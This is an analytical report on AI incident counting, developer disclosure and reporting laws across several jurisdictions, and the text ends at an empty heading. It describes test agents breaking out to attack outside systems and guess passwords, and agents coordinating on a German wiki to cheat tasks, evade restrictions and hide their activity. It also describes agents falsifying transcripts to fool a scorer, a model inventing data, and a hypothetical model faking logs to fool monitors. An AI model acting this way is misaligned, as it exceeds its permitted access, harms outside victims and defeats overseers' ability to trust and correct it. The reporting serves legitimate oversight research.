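The counts also depend on how editors search for incidents. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo. Atherton, the database's lead editor, had seen reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Of the 25 incidents grouped as political influence operations, 14 came from Kosovo. Atherton warns against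 reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

A prominent case can have the same effect on any topic, because editors and journalists then look for similar ones. In September 2026, for example, the database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who was arrested in 2022 after using a licence-plate reader to track his estranged wife. Within days it added a similar case from California. Neither record is evidence that police misuse of these cameras was increasing in September.

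Changes in method can also affect the total. The OECD began using language models to classify incidents in November 2024 and is still relabelling its older entries, so trends across that date may partly reflect the change in software. The AI Incident Database updated its rules in October 2026, with clearer guidance on campaigns and more terms for AI agents.

The total also combines trends that may be moving in different directions. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 put 12 incidents into two groups covering AI agents and cybersecurity. The comparable group for May to July had 11, even though the total had risen by more than a third. This is weak evidence that the number of such incidents held steady, because several agent cases from late July missed the cutoff, but it shows that the total can reach a quarterly record without a record number of incidents involving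 misbehaving agents.

The OECD tries to correct for press interest by dividing incidents and hazards by all AI news events. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD's team reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI news was stable. By the autumn, the OECD's website said the share had fallen. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by the raw total, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If journalists write more about AI companies' stock prices, the incident share falls even if the models behave no better.

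### What never reaches the databases

Both collections miss events that nobody publicises, and their coverage is better in places where their sources are strong. Atherton spent part of early 2026 searching news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe, and found scams that the local press had reported but the database had overlooked for years, including a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. Atherton calls the database's work "always a fraction" of what happens, but nobody has measured how large a fraction.

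Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two samples, and the same method could be used to estimate roughly how many incidents occur. If one list contains n₁ events, another contains n₂, and m events appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if one database has 100 incidents from a given month, another has 400, and 80 appear in both, the estimate is 500, of which the two lists together contain 420. But the formula assumes that events on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Two databases that both rely on the press violate this assumption because they will both include famous incidents and miss unpublicised ones, which would make the estimate too low, perhaps by a great deal.

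The types of harm on record are just as uneven. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's records into categories. It labels 51% of them as intentionally caused and 2% as occurring before the system's release. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents in its malicious-use category. The most common main purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

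A deepfake scam is easier to report than an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions inside a company, because the scam has a victim who can complain and a video that a journalist can show. The 2% figure also partly reflects the database's rules, which normally exclude failures that stay inside testing. The figure therefore does not show that testing is safe, and the best-documented model misconduct of 2026 happened in tests.

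Press attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its entries into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, while others come and go or decline. A declining share may only mean that other themes grew faster.

### Incidents that companies left out of their filings

Official company reports might fill some of these gaps. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often incidents in the AI Incident Database also appear in filings with the US securities regulator in a peer-reviewed study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events for the 12 months after the incident.

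| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the general language was only loosely relevant. It matched only the technology or only the type of harm in 194 of the 278 cases, and matched both in the other 84.

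The search is unlikely to have missed many disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 incidents in the last two groups and found no disclosures it had missed. The share without a specific or legal disclosure stayed between 92.5% and 99% when they tried longer and shorter periods and left out the companies with the most incidents.

The result does not show that the companies broke the law. US securities rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a false answer from a chatbot seldom matters much to the finances of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for 167 of the 307 incidents. The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have large costs or formal legal consequences. Two involved reported losses of about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi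 business. More severe harm may also make disclosure more likely, but seven disclosures are too few to tell.

A count based on filings would mostly measure financial and legal consequences, while the AI Incident Database mostly measures publicity. Neither includes a failure that a company fixed quietly at low cost.

The study also shows why ranking companies by their number of entries is risky. Of the 1,389 incidents, 398 named only individuals or generic actors, and Chincholikar and Chawla could not confidently identify the organisation in another 400. Even among the 307 matched incidents, 22 listed a company that had neither built the system nor decided to use it. In some of these, the company had only hosted someone else's content, and in others it was the victim. In five of Microsoft's 35 incidents, the record merely mentioned the company.

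### Lessons from car crashes and drug side effects

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a nonprofit, wants the US government to collect AI incidents in a national database, and mentions existing systems for aviation and medical devices as precedents. Aviation has an advantage over AI because airlines and regulators know roughly how much people fly. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Raw death counts would have hidden much of that improvement because air travel grew over the same period.

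Even when reporting is compulsory, the counts don't include how much the systems are used. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. The agency warns in its notes on the data that the totals don't account for the number of vehicles on the road or the miles they drive. A company with a large fleet can therefore report the most crashes and still have the lowest crash rate.

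The regulator also cautions that some companies can find out more about crashes than others. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically. With others, the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, and may never learn whether the driver-assistance system was on. As with AI developers, better monitoring produces more reports. Several companies may also report the same crash, so even here researchers have to remove duplicates before counting.

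A report in the US Food and Drug Administration's collection of suspected drug side effects doesn't establish that the drug caused the illness. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, while manufacturers must report any suspected side effects they learn of. The agency warns that many side effects go unreported, that publicity can increase reporting, and that the reports alone can't show how common a side effect is.

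Drug-safety researchers still learn from these reports by checking whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others. The same calculation would work for AI agents. Suppose that 30 of 100 reports about one coding agent involve deleted data, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about other agents. The shares are 30% and 5%, so deletion is six times as common in the first agent's reports.

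A ratio of six would be a good reason to investigate that agent's permissions and behaviour. It would not show that the agent deletes data six times as often, because the agent might have fewer reports of other kinds. One widely publicised deletion could also produce a high ratio by prompting the agent's other customers to report theirs.

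## Why do some developers report more than others?

It is hard to compare AI developers by their published incidents. The best-documented attacks on outside systems in 2026 came from models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Those models may cause more incidents than others, but a developer will also have a longer list if it searches harder, keeps better records or is more willing to publish what it finds.

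Developers that keep more complete records can report more incidents, because a later search can only find events that left a trace. If a company keeps transcripts of 60% of its runs, and its search catches half of the harmful events in them, it will find 30% of all harmful events. A second company with the same models and the same search, but complete transcripts, will find 50% and look worse.

### How searching produces reports

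When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic knew of no break-ins by its own models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its test records on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

The victims probably would not have told Anthropic about the incidents, since the two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed nothing. A public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own transcripts. By the time it was removed, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to the fourth incident, which it came across in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR.

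Anthropic generally stores the transcripts of its benchmark tests. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could not have found the incidents from January and April, and its list would be shorter. A regulator that penalised developers for the number of incidents they reported would therefore give them a reason to delete transcripts.

The Hugging Face breach also prompted two outsiders to search the internet for traces of AI agents: Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher. According to their account, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of website a visitor can alter just by requesting a web address, and its suggestions included early wikis. In late August they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Seetharaman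 and Satter (2026) broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

Other searchers soon found more. Fortune (2026) reported almost 30 edits by agents on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa.

How a developer searches also affects what it finds. OpenAI uses AI judges to review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether something the model did might explain the change. This is a sensible way to find failures that annoy people, but it will be much less useful for finding those that users never notice, such as a plausible but invented figure.

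### Several models under one tester

It is easier to tell whether one developer's models misbehave more when a single tester runs several models and checks all the records in the same way. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) comes close. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Five other models did so in none of the remaining 44. AISI did the searching, kept the records and decided to publish, so differences in how developers do these things can't explain the results.

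If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not fully independent. The result is still better evidence about the two models than the number of incidents each company has published, though it covers only one kind of task.

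Developers also differ in how much dangerous testing they do. A company that never runs long hacking exercises with the safeguards off can't have an incident during one. Its clean record would partly reflect a lack of testing, and it would know less about what its models might do.

### What developers published in 2026

| Event | Who first made it public | Channel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Company statements, later a technical report | 5 days after the breach began (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
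| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | Independent report and news article | 3 to 4 months after it began |
| Six further OpenAI cases | OpenAI | Case reports | About 11 months after the earliest |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic | Incident post | More than 3 months after the earliest, 6 days after discovery |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | Anthropic | Research post | About 8 months |
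| Visa applications by a Claude model | Anthropic | Incident post | About 5 months after the first |
| Attacks during AISI's security tests | AISI | Incident report | 10 days after they began, 7 days after detection |

A reporting delay can look short or long depending on which event it is measured from. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after it made the connection. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission on 26 May, 56 days before the announcement. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and the company published it on 26 August.

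A long delay may also come from slow detection rather than reluctance to publish. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest of the six cases to October 2025, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the October case, and may then have known about it for up to six months before telling the public.

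Both companies also describe their models' tendencies in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A system card can describe a tendency without mentioning any event. For example, Anthropic says its earlier system cards had described both the biased reasoning and the recklessness behind its test incidents. Anthropic also publishes information in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its internal monitoring, and in research case studies intended to give other developers concrete failures to measure.

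Ranking Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would require the same information about each developer's incidents. Several of the best-known findings about their models come from staged tests, often by Palisade or by Anthropic, a competitor. Google DeepMind's researchers, however, published Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures to accept a shutdown. Staged tests don't show how many real incidents each company has had or disclosed.

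Makers of open-weight models also have fewer records to search for incidents. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer normally receives no transcript, so even an honest and diligent developer would depend on users or victims to report a problem. The developer can still search the records of its own training and tests.

### The German wiki

The DseWiki case is the clearest example of outsiders revealing an event before the developer did. For about two months from May, AI agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents created backups. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

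Seetharaman and Satter reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet. This fits the researchers' finding that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI arrived. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters article and did not say when it had learned of it.

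OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because it was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so didn't belong in that report. It also said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. Both reasons have some merit, since a largely dormant wiki full of agents' notes does much less harm than stolen credentials. But agents in both cases had set up an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. The wiki showed that this could happen outside security tests, which would have helped anyone trying to understand the July breach.

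OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such reports go to authorities, not to the public. A developer can therefore comply with a reporting duty and still appear silent.

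### What disclosure costs and earns

A developer that publishes details of an incident gives its critics evidence. Nguyen and colleagues assembled much of their 64-day timeline of OpenAI's failures from its own disclosures. The same material is available to the people behind the lawsuit and to official investigators, including the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, who are investigating separately. A company that had described the same breach in two vague paragraphs would have given them all less evidence.

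Disclosure can also bring new demands. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and the department processed none of the applications. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

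The case for silence depends on the chance of exposure. If a company cares only about its own costs, it will stay silent when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosure

Suppose that exposure would harm a company three times as much as disclosure. Staying silent would then be the better choice for the company only if the chance of exposure was below one in three. Searches like Nightingale's raise that chance for anything agents leave on the public internet, but not for an event inside a company's own network, which outsiders will probably hear about only if the company or an employee tells them.

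OpenAI's experience with the wiki shows how exposure can add to the damage a developer suffers from withholding incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them, it refused to answer. The wiki story later made that refusal look worse. Twelve days after the story appeared, OpenAI published its six further cases.

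Developers do earn some praise for being open. Jackson and Ford thought OpenAI deserved praise for inviting independent investigators, even though they strongly criticised the terms. The blogger Zvi praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build better safeguards and for telling the public about it. Such praise is harder to count than lawsuits, but it is useful to a company that wants customers and regulators to believe its other safety claims.

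### The charge of "doom marketing"

Developers may also gain publicity from disclosure, because a story about a model hacking its way out of a laboratory draws attention to the model's capabilities. Critics accuse developers of "doom marketing", meaning that they publicise dangers to advertise their products.

Some of the companies' language fits the charge. OpenAI, which was preparing to release Astra at the time, called its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and described the breach as a "warning shot" for the world. Anthropic used its own incidents to support its call for a coordinated slowdown, which is a political goal as well as a safety measure.

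Many of the reports describe unimpressive feats and admit the company's mistakes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their main purpose were advertising. Anthropic wrote that its models had used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords and had found no complex vulnerabilities. In its August post, the company admitted that it had accidentally trained models on their own chain of thought in a fraction of runs, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face largely to fool a check that did not exist, and that staff had restarted the tests days after finding a compromised server. In one of its six later cases, a model made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures.

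The DseWiki case is even harder to reconcile with the charge that OpenAI saw stories of colluding agents as good publicity, because it had one for weeks and didn't use it. Hugging Face and AISI also found attacks by AI agents through their own monitoring, and AISI has no model to sell. The events were therefore real, whatever the companies hoped to gain from describing them.

Developers can present incidents in ways that serve their own interests. They choose the adjectives, the order of the facts and the lesson, and even admitting past mistakes can improve a company's reputation. Readers have reason to discount claims about how powerful the models are, but not the admissions of error, which the company had little reason to invent.

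### Staff who raise alarms

Employees are often the only people who know about an incident that left no public trace. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

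Nolan's account of the Reuters story goes further, alleging that executives pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI's denials are about its lawyers, so they don't directly address that allegation. But the allegation comes from unnamed people, and outsiders can't tell whether those people saw the whole disagreement, which may have been about the scope of an investigation rather than secrecy.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The order of events is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI fired them. An outsider would need to know when each researcher gave a warning, what reason OpenAI gave for the firing, and how it had treated other employees who did the same things but hadn't criticised the company. Whatever the reason, colleagues who saw the firings may be more reluctant to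 speak up, which would reduce the number of incidents that reach the public.

Both companies have formal ways for employees to raise concerns. OpenAI's new reporting framework lets any employee flag a suspected case, and anyone who is overruled on whether to disclose it can appeal to senior leaders. Those leaders make the final decision, and they have a lot to lose from a damaging disclosure. Anthropic lists a policy against retaliation toward employees who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The anti-retaliation policy might not cover employees who report an embarrassing incident that didn't breach that framework.

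### Investigators who depend on invitations

Outside investigators have a similar problem, because a developer can decline to invite them again. METR's fear of discouraging future invitations affected how it drafted and edited its Hugging Face report and negotiated redactions, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It needed this kind of access to analyse so many transcripts. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR have to weigh how hard they can press a company without losing access. He called for dozens of investigators who have no relationship with the companies to protect.

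METR's admission matters more for the tone, emphasis and omissions of its report than for its counts of agents and messages. The counts are specific claims that OpenAI or a later investigator could contradict, so softening them would be risky. Softening the rest would be much harder to notice, so mild wording about OpenAI isn't necessarily a finding in the company's favour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies voluntarily inviting investigators.

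### Voluntary rules for publication

After the wiki story, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents as well as the general properties of its models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The framework it released on 16 September sorts cases into three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 business days. The third track, for larger investigations, takes longer and will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties.

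The framework improves the reporting of small cases inside the company, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to learn about. OpenAI also says it favours transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain. But the Hugging Face breach and the DseWiki episode both involved third parties, so they would probably have gone on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin report no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases. Delay is sometimes justified, for example while a victim repairs a flaw, but OpenAI still decides when that reason no longer applies.

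A clear threshold for publication would also help readers interpret a quiet period. Without one, they can't tell whether a developer has had few incidents or reports only the severe ones. Anthropic said in September that it had found nothing else as severe as the break-ins, which did not rule out milder cases such as the visa applications. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament want the EU's AI Office to use its own powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves.

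### How much silence reveals

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has had a serious incident, then learns that it has published none. If the developer would find half of such incidents and publish 40% of those it found, an incident would have a 20% chance of being published. By Bayes' rule, the lack of a report then lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to about 44%. If the developer would find 90% and publish 90% of those, the estimate falls to about 16%.

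A developer that reports no incidents can't be presumed safe unless there is good evidence that it searches well and publishes what it finds. Its silence is no reason to presume it dangerous, though, since developers that have had no incidents are slightly more likely to be silent. Anthropic's silence before 21 July was very weak evidence of safety, because the company had not yet searched the transcripts that contained the break-ins.

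In July, Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out reviews like its own. A review that found no incidents would still be worth publishing if it included how many transcripts the developer had searched, how long it keeps them, and what share of deliberately planted incidents the search had caught. Those figures would make the absence of reported incidents more informative.

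## Why does reporting differ between countries?

How much readers can infer from a developer's silence also depends on whether a law required it to report. Most laws covering AI incidents are new, and the best-known break-ins of 2026 became public through voluntary statements, outside researchers and journalists.

### What the laws require

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but three states have passed frontier AI laws with nearly the same wording. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The third is Illinois's SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats as part of an emerging common model for state laws.

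| Place | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York | The same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
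| Illinois | The same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| China | Network operators, whatever the cause of the incident | 1 to 4 hours | Mainly the cyberspace regulator | No duty to publish |
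| South Korea | Developers above a computing threshold, as part of risk management | None for a single incident | Science ministry | No duty to publish |
| UK and Japan | Nobody, under AI-specific law | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The threshold of 10^26 operations covers only the largest training runs. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at a tenth of that, so its rules cover more developers.

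California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A shorter deadline therefore doesn't make developers notice incidents sooner. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and the company found it in August, so even under a 72-hour rule, the report would have come about seven months after the break-in.

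The EU's reporting deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

All three states exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws. According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, California's summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. So readers will get totals and general descriptions, but probably not enough detail to link an entry to a particular company.

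### One intrusion under each set of rules

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model in a closed security exercise. The model finds a way onto the internet, guesses the password to an outside company's database and copies the records of 5,000 customers. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $200,000. In one version, the model does nothing to hide its actions. In another, it falsifies its log to fool the developer's monitor.

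| Rules | Must the developer report if the model hid nothing? | And if it falsified its log? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Probably not | Uncertain |
| EU, if the research exemption applies | No | No |
| EU, if the exemption does not apply | Probably | Probably |
| China | Probably not | Probably not |
| South Korea | No separate report with a deadline | No separate report with a deadline |
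| UK and Japan | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty |

The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The damage in the example is one five-thousandth of that amount.

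The only other kind of critical safety incident requires no injury, but the model must deceive its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An attack on an outsider isn't enough, so the model that hid nothing probably falls outside the definition. The model that falsified its log meets the deception requirement, but lawyers could disagree about whether copying 5,000 records demonstrates an increased risk of catastrophe.

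The law also leaves out deception during a test designed to elicit it. This wording is narrower than the general exclusion for evaluations that some press accounts describe. The exercise in the example tests whether a model can hack a target, not whether it will deceive its developer, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so copying customers' records could qualify even though nobody was hurt. It might also be a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the code of practice. Neither text sets a minimum number of records for a serious breach.

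China's reporting measures, in force since November 2025, base their thresholds on the size of the damage. An operator generally has to report an incident if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The example falls below both thresholds. A report would also describe a network breach, and the duty as written gives the operator no particular reason to investigate why a model caused it.

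South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to give the science ministry the results of their risk management. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI lets the government look into cases of harm but imposes no penalties.

Data-protection law may still require the company that lost the records to tell a regulator, within 72 hours in both the EU and the UK, but the company can only do so if it knows about the loss. The first victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so only Anthropic could report the intrusions, and most of these laws do not require it to.

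### California's verdict on the Hugging Face breach

California has already applied its definition to a real case. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law, SB 53, didn't cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

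The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had examined the same question in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also thought the exclusion for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, since the breach did limited financial damage and injured nobody.

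Snow and the two lawyers gave their views before METR reported in late August that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The agents hoped to fool a scorer that didn't exist, but that would have been OpenAI's if it had. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July. It is unclear whether a failed attempt to fool a nonexistent check counts as subverting a developer's monitoring, and the condition about catastrophic risk still applies. Snow's conclusion is still a reasonable reading of the law, but it is now harder to defend.

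Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition is circular. A developer has to report an event only if the model was deceptive and the event shows increased risk, but it may need a long investigation to establish either. They would prefer a lower threshold for brief reports and would keep the stricter conditions for more burdensome ones.

Even a report that met the threshold would do little to show how far the model, rather than the setup, caused the incident. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but not the model's instructions, its permissions or the state of the network. A developer could comply fully by writing that a model had escaped a sandbox, without mentioning that an engineer had left the sandbox open.

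New York could fix some of this without a new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) authorises the new office to write rules and to consider requiring more information after an incident. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier, tougher bill, has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

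California's first yearly summary may contain no incidents, even though models from three American companies broke into outside systems in 2026. A count of zero would result from the definition of an incident, and readers could learn very little from it about how the models behaved.

### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The EU's AI Office can demand information that American states can't. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by the end of that month the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can appoint experts to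 evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. METR, by comparison, could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins. The office judged these inadequate and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

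The Commission had not opened formal proceedings in October, although several headlines that month called its requests for information an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

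The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before its release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether that exemption covers models that escape. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' interviews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model has escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

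Scannell's reading fits the wording better if the model was unreleased, because most of the Act's duties apply to models on the market, and breaking into a company doesn't put a model on the market. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, because there is little reason for a rule meant to protect laboratory experiments to cover an attack on someone else's servers. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and neither company planned to test its model on real victims.

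Oddly, under the Commission's reading, if the same model escaped twice in the same way and only one of the victims had customers in Europe, the Act would apply to only one of the escapes. This may be why the office asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

The Commission has other possible arguments. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exemption might depend on whether OpenAI had released that model in the EU by then. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

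In the meantime, uncertainty about the exemption makes European reports hard to interpret. OpenAI did file one about the German wiki, but a cautious company may report an event that it believes the law doesn't cover, and another could withhold a similar event in good faith. According to Euronews, the Commission's scientific advisers are concerned that many incidents go unreported, though they didn't estimate how many.

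### Why few reports come from China

The best-documented break-ins of 2026 all involved American models, although Chinese developers also release capable agents. Most of the possible reasons for this difference are unrelated to how the models behave.

One reason is that developers find model misbehaviour mainly when they look for it. In China, universities and state-backed laboratories have done much of the published testing for loss of control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a risk assessment in July 2025 that covered strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. This work produces test findings rather than incident reports, because the tests are staged, and it can't be used to find out what happened in a company's own training runs.

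Many leading Chinese developers also release their models' weights, so they have no transcripts to search when other people run the models.

Second, information may reach the authorities without reaching the public. China's incident rules require operators to notify regulators within hours but don't require publication. Separate rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and restrict anyone from publishing details before a fix is available. If a model escaped through an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, a Chinese company might be unable to describe the escape fully for some time. Reports in California and New York are subject to similar confidentiality, so this is a difference of degree.

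None of this is evidence that Chinese companies are hiding incidents, and the lack of reports is at most weak evidence that they have had none. If a serious incident at a Chinese developer had a 2% chance of becoming public in English (an invented figure), a reader who thought it 50% likely that one had happened would lower that estimate only to about 49.5% after seeing no report.

### The mining agent in the ROME paper

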